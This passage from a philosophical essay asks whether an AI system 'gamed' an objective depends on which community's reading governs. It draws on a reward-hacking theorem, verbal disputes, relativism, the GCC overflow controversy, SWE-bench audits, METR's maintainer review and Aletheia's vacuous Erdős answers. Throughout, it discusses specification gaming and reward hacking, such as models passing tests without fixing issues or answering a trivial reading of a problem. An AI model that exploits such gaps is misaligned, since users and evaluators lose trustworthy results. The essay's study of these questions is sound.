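summed over all states and actions. We can picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are these counts, and each reward function as an arrow. A policy's value rises as its point moves in the direction of the arrow. Ignore any part of an arrow that points where no policy can move, and scale both arrows to length one, calling them *r*₁ and *r*₂. Now take a small step in the direction *d* = *r*₁ − *r*₂. The first value changes in proportion to *r*₁ · *d* = 1 − *r*₁ · *r*₂, and the second in proportion to *r*₂ · *d* = *r*₁ · *r*₂ − 1. Unless the arrows are identical, the first of these is positive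 and the second negative. An open set always has room for such a step. This is only a sketch, and the full proof also has to show that small adjustments to a policy's probabilities can move its point in every available direction.

Skalse and colleagues do not discuss linguistic communities, so what follows is an inference from their theorem. Their definition is symmetric, so neither reward function has to be the true one, and the two can express different communities' readings of an objective. If both functions are non-trivial and they are not equivalent, and if the system can choose from an open set of policies, then some change of policy improves its behaviour on one reading and worsens it on the other. A developer who trains a system to do better on engineers' reading therefore has no general guarantee that it won't do worse on users' reading.

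### Conditions on the theorem

The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. A community's reading may not fit that form. For example, whether a chess win was fair depends on where the moves came from, so the state would have to include a record of that. Some readings might not fit even with such additions to the state, and the inference fails for those.

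The theorem still applies to the set of policies whose value is within some small distance of the best, and to the set of nearly deterministic policies, because both contain an open set. Considering only good policies, on the grounds that training will discard the bad ones, therefore doesn't avoid the result.

Finite sets of policies are an exception. If such a set has at least two policies with different counts, every reward function has a non-trivial partner that is unhackable with it but not equivalent to it. The deterministic policies, which involve no randomness, form such a set. But this guarantees only that some such partner exists, so the readings of two particular communities may still conflict.

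An example adapted from the paper illustrates the exception, with a householder and a cleaning firm in place of the paper's true reward and proxy. A robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the householder takes "clean the house" to cover all three rooms, the firm takes it to cover only the attic and the bedroom, and each covered room is worth 1. No switch among the eight possible combinations raises one party's score and lowers the other's. If the firm counts only the attic, there is such a switch. Changing from cleaning the attic alone to cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen lowers the firm's score from 1 to 0 and raises the householder's from 1 to 2.

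The first case is free of conflict only if the robot's choices can't be random. If the robot tosses a coin each day to decide whether to clean the attic, and does nothing else, it scores 0.5 on average with both the firm and the householder. Cleaning just the kitchen every day scores 0 with the firm and 1 with the householder, so the firm prefers the coin toss and the householder prefers the kitchen.

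Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", because it counts any reversal, however small, and because a system may never find the harmful change that makes a proxy hackable. They suggest that later work might ignore differences below some threshold. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a less strict definition, which Laidlaw and colleagues proposed in 2024. It applies only to a proxy that is correlated with the true reward under some reference policy, and it counts the proxy as hackable only if the policy that is best by the proxy does worse than the reference policy by the true reward. Two communities' readings could therefore conflict under the stricter definition but not under this one, because a system trained on one reading might still do better than the reference policy on the other.

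The theorem shows that readings which differ only in detail can still pull a system in opposite directions. It does not show that gaming will occur, because the behaviour would also have to fit the literal text and do badly enough on *C*'s reading to fail it.

### Relative to a community or to a judge

A tournament arbiter and a security researcher can agree on every entry in the table of chess scores, because each verdict is relative to a community. The arbiter can see that altering the position is a success in a security contest, although she would ban a player for it, and the researcher can see that tournament players would call it gaming. If they disagreed about an entry, at least one of them would be wrong about what some community accepts.

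The difficulty arises when a verdict, such as "the model gamed its task", names no community. If something about the task settles which community governs, the verdict is short for one that names that community, and the judge's preferences don't affect whether it is true. But if the judge may choose the community, the verdict is observer-relative in the narrow sense, even though no entry in the table is.

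It matters a great deal when a judge chooses the community, because naming it before the run commits her to a reading of the objective. She may then have to say that a model she admires gamed the task, and anyone can check her verdict against the reading she announced. Two judges who name different communities in advance may still reach different verdicts, but each verdict is predictable.

A judge who waits until she has seen the behaviour before choosing a community can reach whichever verdict she likes, provided the behaviour fits the text and one community accepts it while another rejects it. Both of the winning behaviours in the table meet these conditions. A company whose model had altered the position could say that the task tested resourcefulness, and a competitor could say of the same run that the model had cheated at chess. Each would be accurately describing some community's reading.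 The company would be much like a designer who decides what she intended only after the robot has flipped the block.

### Is the dispute merely verbal?

If the arbiter says that the model gamed its task and the researcher denies it, though both know exactly what the model did, their disagreement can seem to be only about words.

Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, starts with a story from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves to keep the tree between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? James thought the answer depends on what one means by "go round", and that once we distinguish the meanings, there is nothing left to argue about. Chalmers calls a dispute broadly verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of an expression and the dispute arises wholly because of that disagreement.

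To detect such disputes, he recommends banning the disputed word and seeing whether the parties still disagree about any part of the original dispute. In the chess case, we should ban "gamed", "cheated" and "hacked", then introduce "gamed₁" for what fails the tournament reading and "gamed₂" for what fails the contest reading. The arbiter and the researcher will agree that the model gamed₁ the task and did not game₂ it. If they have nothing else in the original dispute to disagree about, it was verbal.

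Real arguments may still involve some disagreement after the words are banned. The arbiter may believe that whoever typed the instruction would have been dismayed by the result, while the researcher may believe that person would have been delighted. They can express this disagreement about a person without using any of the banned words.

Even a wholly verbal dispute can matter. Chalmers gives the examples of laws, contracts and promises, where we have to settle what a word covers to know whether somebody has kept to them. In a Monty Python sketch, a man who has paid five pounds for an argument complains that he is getting mere contradiction. Whether he got what he paid for depends on whether contradiction counts as an argument. An AI objective is like a contract in that what "win" covers determines whether the model did the task, and perhaps whether its score stands.

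A verbal dispute can still have a right answer. In a variation on James's story, both parties defer to their linguistic community about the meaning of "go round", and the community uses it with a single meaning. One party then asserts exactly what the other denies, so one of them is wrong, though Chalmers still counts the dispute as verbal. Similarly, if the arbiter and the researcher both defer to the same community about "win", one of them is mistaken.

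If they defer to different communities, they may start arguing about which one governs the instruction. Chalmers's discussion of Pluto suggests that he would still call their original dispute verbal. In his example, people agree that the president of the astronomical society decides what "planet" means, but they might disagree about whether Pluto is a planet because they disagree about who the president is. That question is factual, but it bears on Pluto only through the word "planet", so he doesn't count it as part of the dispute about Pluto itself. Calling a dispute verbal doesn't resolve it, though, and the model's score may depend on which community governs the instruction.

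### Negotiating the use of a word

Plunkett and Sundell (2013) argue in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* that two people can use a word in different senses and still genuinely disagree. In one example, Oscar and Callie are cooking chili. He says it is spicy, and she says it isn't. They agree about how it tastes, and there is no settled threshold for "spicy" that either could be wrong about. But cooks tend to stop adding spice once everyone calls a dish spicy, so what they call it matters to both of them. Each is recommending a way of using the word. Plunkett and Sundell call this kind of dispute a metalinguistic negotiation.

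This contrasts with an example from the linguist Chris Barker. A visitor at a party asks what counts as tall in this country, and somebody points to the physicist Richard Feynman and says, "Feynman is tall." The visitor can already see Feynman's height, so he learns the local standard. Anyone who replied that Feynman is not tall would be right or wrong about that standard.

An argument about gaming could be of either sort. If a chess federation had set the task for a tournament, the arbiter would be reporting a standard that already applied, like the guest who points to Feynman. If nobody had settled whose reading counted, she and the researcher would be more like the two cooks. The label also has consequences here, since people who agree that a model gamed a task will probably throw out its score and rewrite the task. This explains why the argument can continue after everyone agrees on the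 facts, which would be hard to understand if the argument were merely verbal.

Negotiating what a word means works less well when the behaviour being judged has already happened. Oscar and Callie can agree on a threshold for "spicy" and then decide whether to add more spice. If the arbiter and the researcher agree today on what "win" covers, their agreement can govern the next run, but the model had no access to it during the last one, so they may be presenting a new rule as a finding about that run.

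Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, argues more generally that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for genuine disputes about values. The chess case gives this claim some support. Even if the researcher ends the negotiation by agreeing to use "gaming" as tournament players do, she may still think that the model did nothing wrong, and the arbiter may still think that it did.

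### Truth relative to an assessor

A bolder explanation of the dispute is that the arbiter's verdict is true from her point of view and false from the researcher's. MacFarlane (2006), in *Relativism and Disagreement*, works out what this would mean for words such as "delicious" and "funny".

MacFarlane begins with contextualism, the view that words like "delicious" covertly refer to the speaker. On this view, "Apples are delicious" means that they taste good to me. But then if you say they are not delicious, you are only describing your own taste, and we disagree no more than two people who say "My name is John" and "My name is not John". A contextualist can reply that people in a conversation speak about a shared standard, but this can't explain disagreement between people who never talk to each other. MacFarlane imagines two research groups, unaware of each other, who reach opposite conclusions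 about where an epidemic probably came from. Two laboratories that wrote separate reports on the same chess run would be in that situation.

Abe and Ben may instead be talking about the same claim, that apples are delicious, which is true or false only relative to a standard of taste. If each speaker's own standard determines whether his statement is accurate, Abe can be accurate in accepting the claim and Ben in rejecting it. MacFarlane calls this view nonindexical contextualism and doesn't regard it as real relativism, because there is still no real disagreement. Wright (2016), in *Assessment-Sensitivity and the Manifestation Challenge*, observes that the view may look at first like a decent version of what most people mean by relativism, since it allows for "your truth" and "my truth".

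In real relativism, according to MacFarlane (2005) in *Making Sense of Relative Truth*, whoever assesses a statement supplies the standard, so the claim is assessment-sensitive. Ben finds what Abe said inaccurate by his own standard, and Abe finds it accurate by his. No assessor can count both Abe's acceptance and Ben's rejection as accurate, so the two really disagree. But neither can show the other to be wrong in a way the other must accept, and the argument ends only if somebody's standard changes. MacFarlane suggests that the purpose of such words may be to create this kind of controversy. People find it uncomfortable, so it pushes them towards having the same tastes.

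There are reasons to doubt that "gaming" is like this. If it were, verdicts would be observer-relative in the narrow sense, and naming communities carefully would not help. MacFarlane loved fish sticks when he was ten, now says that they are not delicious, and thinks he disagrees with his younger self. By contrast, an arbiter who left chess for computer security would probably not decide that all her old verdicts about cheating were false. And if she learned that the instruction she was judging came from a security contest, she would probably withdraw the charge of gaming, whatever her own habits as a chess player. In both cases her verdict depends on the community attached to the task rather than her own. These are guesses about how people talk, and a survey could prove them wrong.

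If the guesses are right, a verdict of gaming that names no community still implicitly refers to one, much as contextualists say, but the task determines which one. When the task has a governing community, the problem of lost disagreement goes away, because the arbiter and the researcher are making opposite claims about the same thing and at most one of them is right. When it has none, they may be negotiating over which community should govern it. Sundell and Plunkett claim in *Metalinguistic Negotiation* that analyses of this kind seriously undermine the main arguments for assessment-relative theories. That seems fair here, because relativism's main attraction was that it promised to explain disagreement, and negotiation can explain it without making truth depend on the assessor.

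### More than one admissible reading

When nothing settles which community governs, a judge can also decline to pick one. Under supervaluation, a philosophical method for handling vague words, a sentence is true if it is true on every admissible way of making its words precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise indeterminate. MacFarlane's definition of accuracy similarly requires a claim to be true in all the circumstances relevant to it.

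For gaming, we replace the single community *C* with a set of admissible communities. A behaviour is definitely gaming if it games the objective relative to every community in the set, definitely not gaming if it does so relative to none, and indeterminate otherwise. If all three communities in the chess table are admissible, losing by one's own play is definitely not gaming, and both ways of winning are indeterminate. If we leave out the security contest because nobody presented the task as one, altering the stored position becomes definitely gaming. Taking moves from another engine stays indeterminate because the tournament players and the casual user still disagree.

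The literal half of the definition needs the same treatment. If the admissible literal conventions include those of the tournament player who denies that the model "won" at all, it is indeterminate whether altering the position was gaming or plain failure. But if the security contest is left out, the model still definitely did not fulfil the objective, and for many purposes that is more useful to know.

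Under supervaluation, "the model either gamed the task or did not" is true because it holds on every admissible reading, even when neither half is definitely true. Many people find this hard to accept for vague words, though it is perhaps less strange for an instruction that two groups read differently.

A more practical problem is that somebody has to decide which communities are admissible. Adding a community can make a definite verdict indeterminate, but it can never make an indeterminate verdict definite. A company can therefore avoid a definite verdict of gaming by getting one tolerant community admitted, and a critic can prevent a definite acquittal by getting one strict community admitted. A judge who can draw up the list after seeing the run has much the same freedom as one who can pick a single community at that point.

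## Should engineers' conventions decide?

Engineers probably belong near the top of any list of communities whose reading of an AI objective might count, because they write most reward functions, test suites and benchmark rules, usually for other engineers. But a group that writes a faulty objective may not be a good judge of whether a system gamed it. Choosing engineers also assumes that they read the same text in the same way, which a long dispute about the programming language C and recent studies of AI coding systems give reason to doubt.

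### Why engineers have a claim

A writer relies on conventions that she expects her readers to share. A programmer who adds a test to a project expects other programmers to read it, so on Lewis's account their shared conventions give the test its meaning. Putnam's account also supports using programmers' conventions. A manager who asks for software that "passes the regression tests" will usually let a programmer tell her what a regression test is (a check that a change has not broken something that used to work).

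Engineers also know what a test conventionally stands for. Suppose a test gives the numbers 2 and 3 to a function called "add" and expects 5. Someone who has never programmed might think a function that always returns 5 does everything the test requires. A programmer knows that whoever wrote the test picked one sum to stand for addition in general, because nobody can test every sum. The same goes for metrics. Engineers measure a model's accuracy on examples they kept out of its training because they want to know how it will do on new ones, so they object if somebody trains the model on the test examples. Without this knowledge, a judge could compare a system's behaviour with the text of an objective but could not say what the text was for.

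Another reason is practical. An engineer will have to repair the objective if it is faulty, so she needs a verdict in terms she can act on.

### Judging their own specification

If engineers' conventions decide what an objective means, the group that wrote a faulty specification also rules on whether a system gamed it. That could bias the ruling in either direction. A team that wants to report a high score has a reason to say the system did what the benchmark required, while a team whose product has embarrassed a customer has a reason to blame the system for gaming a sound objective. Some researchers may not mind gaming at all, because they see exploiting a loophole as a sign of a strong algorithm.

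A defender of engineers can reply that the conventions belong to the profession, not the author. Any competent programmer can see that a function that always returns 5 doesn't add, so the judge can come from another team or company. Using an outside judge addresses the author's personal stake, but it does less about habits that the whole profession shares. If engineers everywhere measure a chatbot's helpfulness by its users' ratings, an engineer from another company may see nothing wrong with a chatbot that raised its ratings by flattery.

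The reply also assumes that engineers with no stake in the matter agree about what the text requires. They would presumably agree most when the text is formal.

### A check that the compiler deleted

C is more than forty years old, and programmers still write operating systems in it. A compiler translates their code into machine instructions, and an international standard specifies how compilers must handle that code. A C program is therefore something like an objective for the compiler, although a compiler is not an AI system.

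The C standard leaves some cases open. Svoboda's *Educational Undefined Behavior White Paper* quotes the current definition of undefined behaviour, which is behaviour "for which this document imposes no requirements". It arises when a program uses an erroneous or nonportable construct, or erroneous data. An earlier version, ISO's *undefined behavior* (2005), gives the example of integer overflow, which occurs when the result of a calculation is too large for the space the program has set aside for it. On most machines, an ordinary C integer can't exceed 2,147,483,647.

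In January 2007, a programmer complained to the developers of GCC, a widely used C compiler, that it had removed a check against overflow. The complaint is felix-gcc (2007), in *assert(int+100 > int) optimized away*. The function below makes the same check, and simplifies the test program in Allbery (2019), in *Controversy and exploitability of gcc issue 30475*:

```c
int add_hundred(int a) {
  assert(a + 100 > a);
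  return a + 100;
}
```

The second line should stop the program unless a + 100 is greater than a. In ordinary arithmetic that is always true, but when a machine adds 100 to the largest integer, the result usually wraps round to a large negative number. The programmer relied on this to make the check fail and stop the program before an attacker could take advantage of the error. GCC deleted the check, so when the GCC developer Richard Biener ran the test program, it carried on and printed −2147483549 as the sum of 2147483647 and 100.

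Compiler writers justify the deletion by considering two cases. If a + 100 does not overflow, it is greater than a, and the check has no effect. If it does overflow, the standard imposes no requirements, so any result is allowed, including carrying on as though the check had succeeded. Removing the check therefore never breaks the standard's rules, and it may make the program faster.

GCC's developers closed the complaint as "RESOLVED INVALID". They pointed out that programmers could turn on an option to make integers wrap, and Allbery shows that the check then works as its author expected. Biener also gave a way to write the check within the standard, by testing beforehand whether a is greater than the largest integer minus 100. To felix-gcc, the standard's requirements did not matter, because people's safety depended on existing code that GCC had broken.

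Each side accused the other of taking advantage of the text. Yodaiken (2017), in *The C standard versus C and the mother of all hacks*, charges compiler developers with using "a loophole in the C Standard". Drea Pinski, who answered most of the complaint for GCC, said programmers had "abused signed overflow", and told felix-gcc that the code was in "C+signedintegeroverflowaswrapping", not C. Pinski was in effect describing a second language with its own speakers. If the program is read as those speakers read it, the compiler followed the letter of the standard but missed the point of the program. On the compiler writers' reading, it correctly translated an incorrect program.

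Testing the code didn't settle the matter either. Biener and felix-gcc got different results from the same version of GCC, apparently because only one of them had switched on the optimiser, the part of a compiler that makes programs faster. According to a message published by Openwall (2019), Clang, another compiler, keeps the check at its lowest level of optimisation but deletes it at a high one.

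### What "undefined" permits

The two sides also read the definition of undefined behaviour differently. In the complaint about GCC, ian (2007) took it to mean that the compiler "can do anything at all". Yodaiken (2021) argues in *Undefined behavior in C is a reading error* that this is a misreading. He quotes the Rationale, which explains the committee's reasons and describes undefined behaviour as giving compiler writers "license not to catch certain program errors that are difficult to diagnose". That license is narrower than permission to assume the errors never happen.

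A note to the definition lists possibilities ranging from "ignoring the situation completely with unpredictable results" to stopping with an error message. Under this wording, a compiler that deletes the check could be said either to ignore the overflow or to make use of it. The standard defines its own key term, as technical standards commonly do, but the definition is in ordinary prose, and people can dispute its meaning too.

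The committee could have settled the argument. Weimer (2019), who took part in the same discussion as Allbery, says that proposals for stricter requirements on overflow come up repeatedly in the standards committees but are never adopted. This is some evidence that the committee accepts the compiler writers' reading, or at least that too few members are willing to rule it out.

Keaton (2018) explains in *Implicit Undefined Behavior in C* that if the C standard does not mention a subject, it imposes no requirements, so the behaviour is undefined. In ordinary conversation, requirements can apply without being stated, so the programmer who wanted the failing tests to pass did not need to add that the tests must stay. Engineers are used to both conventions. An agent that applied the rule for standards to a casual request would treat anything the request left out as permitted.

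Compiler writers have a reason to prefer the stricter reading. In a 2015 exchange on the mailing list of LLVM, the project that includes Clang, the developer Renato Golin asked whether compilers ought to guess "the authors' intentions and do that instead of what they asked". Golin (2015) argued in *C as used/implemented in practice* that only the standards were reliable. In the same exchange, Northover (2015) summed up the other side, with some admitted spin, as "Do What I Mean, I Can't Be Bothered To Get My Code Right". Sewell (2015), a Cambridge computer scientist who had contributed to the standards, replied that they were neither completely unambiguous nor a good guide to what programmers could assume in practice. Golin's argument is strong for compilers, which can't ask what a programmer meant, but weaker for coding agents, which people use partly because they can work out what is left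 unsaid.

### A survey of C experts

Sewell was one of a group that had tried to find out what C experts believe about how the language handles memory, especially pointers, which are values that record a location in memory. The group reported the results in *Into the Depths of C* (Memarian, Matthiesen and colleagues, 2016).

In early 2013 the researchers put 42 questions, with code examples, to a small number of experts, including contributors to the standards committees, compiler writers and systems programmers. The questions worked best in conversations that lasted several hours. For a second survey in 2015, the researchers cut the list to 15 questions and left out the code. They stopped asking about the standard and asked only about practice, typically whether a piece of code would work in normal compilers and whether real programs relied on it. They circulated the survey through technical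 mailing lists and a blog that many C experts read, and received 323 responses. Of these respondents, 230 reported expertise in systems programming, 70 in the C standard and 64 in compiler internals.

One question was what happens when a program reads a variable that it has never given a value. Forty-three per cent said this is undefined behaviour, so the compiler may do anything with the program. Thirty-five per cent said the program will get an arbitrary value, and the same one if it reads the variable again. Most of the rest chose something in between. A Lewis convention requires people to expect one another to conform, and these experts could not have expected that of one another on this point.

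On other questions, most respondents shared a view that differed from the standard. The standard clearly prohibits comparing which of two pointers is greater when they point to separately allocated objects. Sixty per cent said that this would work in normal compilers, and a third knew of real code that relied on it. A strict reading of the standard also forbids using an array of characters to hold other types of value, but 76 per cent said that programmers could do this. A GCC contributor warned that it was not safe. The only unanimous answer in the 2013 survey was "don't know", given to a question about the rules behind this last case.

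Altogether, Memarian and colleagues drew up 85 questions about pointers and memory. They found the standard unclear on 39 of them and practice unclear on 27, and on 27 they found significant differences between the standard and practice. (Some questions must count under more than one heading, because the figures add up to 93.)

The respondents were volunteers, not a random sample, and whether code will work is a slightly different question from what it means. In The Shape of Code's blog post *A survey of opinions on the behavior of various C constructs* (2016), one respondent complains of having to second-guess what the questioners were asking. Respondents who knew about compilers or the standard answered much as everyone else did, though those who knew the standard were a little more pessimistic. Replacing "engineers" with one of these specialisms would therefore probably not help, because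 the specialists disagree among themselves.

### Tests that reject correct solutions

Engineers also disagree about the objectives they set for AI systems. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, tests whether a model can fix problems in real software. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) submitted to one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix. Its solution must pass the tests from the original fix, which the model does not see, as well as regression tests.

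Some of the tests rejected correct solutions, so in 2024 OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers assigned to each. The company kept 500 and named the set SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's second review, which covered 138 tasks in this set that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each task, and another team checked any fault they found.

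The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks, or 59.4 per cent. In its summary, OpenAI says that at least this share have tests that reject correct solutions, but its fuller account also counts faults in the task descriptions. The percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had selected tasks that a strong model kept failing. The 82 faulty tasks are about 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500, and the reviewers did not check the 362 tasks that weren't selected.

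In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required details of one solution. One issue is a request for a diagram-drawing tool to show the types that programmers have written into their code. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests load that function by name, but the name isn't in the issue. A model will fail the tests if it makes the diagrams show the types but gives its function a different name.

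In another 18.8 per cent, the tests were too wide because they checked for things that the task description left out. For example, one description reports a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three faults. Models often correctly fixed the fault described and then failed the tests for the other two.

These failures are the reverse of gaming, since the model does what the issue describes but fails the literal test. Some passes are just as hard to classify. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. To pass one of them, a model had to use a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later release of the software, so its pass was better evidence of its memory than of its ability to program.

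The second review is evidence against the worry that engineers will always defend their own specifications, because engineers found fault with tests that other engineers had written and a panel had approved. OpenAI had an interest in the result, since its own model had been failing these tasks. But it also reported, against that interest, that every leading model it tested, including its own, had seen some of the tasks or solutions in training, which would inflate their scores.

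OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. According to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, about 30 per cent of the 731 tasks in its public part had faults serious enough to misrepresent how well a model does. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* offers the explanation that programmers write the tests in a code change to check that change, not to define what every acceptable solution must do. A test may therefore have a different meaning when somebody takes it from a project and makes it the rule of a benchmark.

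### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

The maintainers of an open-source project decide which changes to accept, or merge, into its code. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches, or sets of changes, that five AI models had written for 95 issues. All but 31 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch. METR asked them to review as they normally would, except that they should not reject a patch for failing to add tests.

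The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR therefore reported the models' results as a share of this human baseline, so a model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted would score 50 per cent. The models' acceptance rates were on average about 35 percentage points below their benchmark scores before this adjustment, and about 24 points below after it. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

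Maintainers rejected some patches because they failed to fix the problem or had bugs, and others because they broke unrelated code. They also rejected patches that worked but were verbose or did not follow the project's standards. A patch of the first kind passes the tests without doing what they were meant to check, so it meets the definition of gaming relative to maintainers, even though the model never saw the tests and so could not have aimed at a gap in them. Many people would prefer to call that an ordinary failure that the tests didn't catch. A badly written patch that works is an even weaker example of gaming, because a maintainer can agree that it resolves the issue and still refuse to merge it.

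METR does not claim that the models cannot write acceptable patches. The models had one attempt each, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review, and better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and later ones may do better. The sample of maintainers was also very small.

The 68 per cent figure means that maintainers turned down almost a third of the patches that their own projects had once accepted. They rated about 85 per cent of these patches as at least four-fifths of the way to being acceptable, so METR attributes part of the disagreement to personal judgment about the last details. The conditions were also unusual, since the issues were old and the reviewers lacked their usual automatic checks. Still, the maintainers of a project evidently do not all judge patches in the same way.

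### Three readings of "resolve this issue"

A test author, a maintainer and a person who reads benchmark scores can each take "resolve this issue" to require something different. The test author wants to know whether the software now does what her own change was meant to achieve. The maintainer wants a patch that she can merge and others can maintain for years. METR asks whether people who read the scores may take 60 per cent to mean that a model can resolve 60 per cent of real open-source issues. These readers care whether the reported problem has gone away, and perhaps how much work somebody would still have to do.

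A patch that makes the diagrams show the types but doesn't contain a function called `get_annotation` fails the tests. The maintainer may still be happy to merge it, and the benchmark's users would want it to count as a success. If a patch works but is a mess, it passes the tests and the maintainer sends it back. Users may disagree about whether it should count, depending on whether they will have to maintain the code.

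In the first case, the engineer who wrote the tests might disagree with their result. If she saw the patch, she would probably say that it resolved the issue, and that she had used the name only because her own solution happened to contain that function. If so, nobody who worked on the project holds the strictest reading. It arose when benchmark builders took tests that had always been used alongside human review and used them alone.

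### Are engineers one community?

Engineers are one linguistic community in crude cases. Hardly any would say that a function that always returns 5 can add, or that deleting tests repairs a program. They also share much technical vocabulary. Pinski and felix-gcc both knew what an integer was and what the compiler had done to the check. They could not have had their argument without that much agreement.

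Jackman's picture of language as a shared project suggested that a linguistic community extends as far as its members accept correction from one another. By that test, GCC's developers and their critics belonged to separate communities on overflow, because the critics would not accept correction from the standard and the developers would not accept it from existing code. The boundary is less sharp for SWE-bench. A benchmark builder would presumably believe a maintainer who said that a patch broke other code, but might not accept the maintainer's views on style as a reason to mark the patch wrong.

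Engineers' conventions can settle whether a coding agent gamed its objective by emptying the tests, but not whether a patch that works but is hard to read has resolved an issue. The second question requires naming a smaller group, such as the project's maintainers. Smaller groups often agree more, though reviews of old patches show that they don't always. They are also closer to the people who wrote the objective, and the team that wrote it has the most to gain from the verdict.

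## Should domain experts' conventions decide?

Physicians and mathematicians seldom write the reward functions or test suites for AI systems that work in their fields, so they have less reason than engineers to defend those functions and tests. They also know what the technical words in an objective apply to, though that may not be enough to say what somebody wanted when she used them.

### Why experts have a claim

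Suppose a hospital tells a system to flag every X-ray that shows a pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air leaking into the space between the lung and the chest wall. The manager who types the instruction may be unable to recognise one. If a radiologist told her that a suspicious line was only a fold of skin, she would accept the correction, much as Putnam relied on others to tell elms from beeches and Burge's patient accepted his doctor's word about arthritis. Likewise, the engineer who builds the system can check whether its answers match a file of labels, but not whether the labels are right.

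Experts also know what people in their field leave unsaid. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes Google DeepMind's library of mathematical problems, gives an example from a list by the mathematician Ben Green. Green meant one problem, about sets of whole numbers up to *N*, to apply only when *N* is sufficiently large, but he didn't say so. Someone who missed this could answer it with a small counterexample that would not interest him.

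### Two hundred answers to Erdős's problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom has collected on a website since 2023. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* what happened when Google DeepMind ran a research agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems that the site still listed as open in December 2025.

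Aletheia uses the Gemini Deep Think model and includes a component that checks answers written in ordinary mathematical prose. This check left 212 answers that might be correct. Human mathematicians could not clearly grade 12 of them, sometimes because the question was open-ended. They graded the other 200 as follows.

| Grade | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
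| Technically correct, but not for the intended problem | 50 | 25% |
| Meaningfully correct | 13 | 6.5% |

Only 13 of the 63 technically correct answers solved the problem Erdős seems to have had in mind. Feng and colleagues call the other 50 "mathematically vacuous". A few of the 50 problems contained a mistake, either on the website or in Erdős's papers. More often, a technical term had several accepted meanings and Aletheia picked the wrong one. "Convolution", for instance, names more than one way of combining two functions. Bloom's site states the definitions it uses, but nobody had given them to Aletheia.

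Under the two-index definition of gaming, a vacuous answer games the problem relative to mathematicians because it fits one accepted meaning of the text but not their reading of it. But the study gives no evidence that Aletheia was avoiding a harder question. A student given the same text without the site's definitions might have made the same choice, and her teacher would probably have blamed the question. A judgment about what an answer achieves can therefore be correct without explaining why the system gave it.

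### An easy answer to a hard problem

Erdős Problem 728 is about factorials. The factorial *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. The problem asks for whole numbers *a*, *b* and *n* such that

*a*! *b*! divides *n*! (*a* + *b* − *n*)!

and the gap *a* + *b* − *n* is greater than *C* log *n*, where *C* is a constant. Both *a* and *b* must also be greater than some fixed fraction of *n*. The literal statement put no upper limit on either number or on the gap.

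Choosing *a* = *b* = *n* meets all these conditions. The gap is then *n*, which is greater than *C* log *n* once *n* is large, and the divisibility condition holds because *n*! *n*! divides itself. This answers the question as written, but mathematicians do not regard it as a solution to Problem 728.

According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026), Kevin Barreto of the University of Cambridge announced a proof of one version of the problem on 4 January 2026. He had obtained it from two AI systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle. The wording on Bloom's site was vague, and it was unclear whether Erdős had meant that version. People on the site's forum agreed to count the proof as a partial result. They also settled on a better version, which they took to be the real problem, and by 6 January the same two systems had produced a proof of it.

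In the result Sothanaphan presents, the gap must lie between two fixed multiples of log *n*, and *a* and *b* must each be at most *cn* for some fixed *c* < 1. When *n* is large, either condition rules out *a* = *b* = *n*.

### Weaker statements in Lean

Aristotle writes its proofs for Lean, a proof assistant that checks each step of a proof written in a formal language. *LeanMarathon* (2026) mentions how few of Aletheia's answers were meaningfully correct and claims that a complete Lean proof closes this gap. A Lean check would certainly have exposed the flawed arguments. But the 50 vacuous answers were valid arguments about the wrong statement, and Lean can't check whether a statement is the one somebody meant. Feng and colleagues say that formal verification can't help with misread problems, and they seem to be right.

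The formal statement can also be wrong. The benchmark miniF2F includes a problem from the 1990 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and its original Lean version assumed that three expressions were not zero. According to *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), contestants were not given these assumptions, and the theorem can be proved without them. The extra assumptions made the Lean version weaker than the original problem, so a system could pass the benchmark's check without proving three facts it would otherwise have had to prove. The revised benchmark omits the assumptions.

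*Formal Conjectures* calls a formal statement that fails to capture the intended mathematics a misformalization. Contributors have fixed 291 of the 7,559 statements in its library. In 140 of these, the person writing the Lean version had misrepresented the informal text, for example by leaving out a condition. Another 103 came from overlooking how Lean treats numbers and operations. Only 23 came from conventions that the source had left unstated, and 16 from mistakes in the source. Most were therefore translation errors that a careful reader could have caught without guessing what anyone meant.

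An audit of 100 statements in one of the library's test sets found at least 14 that were unfaithful. Four of these were impossible to prove, and seven were at least as hard as the intended problem. Only three were weaker than intended, which means few of the errors could have given a system undeserved credit.

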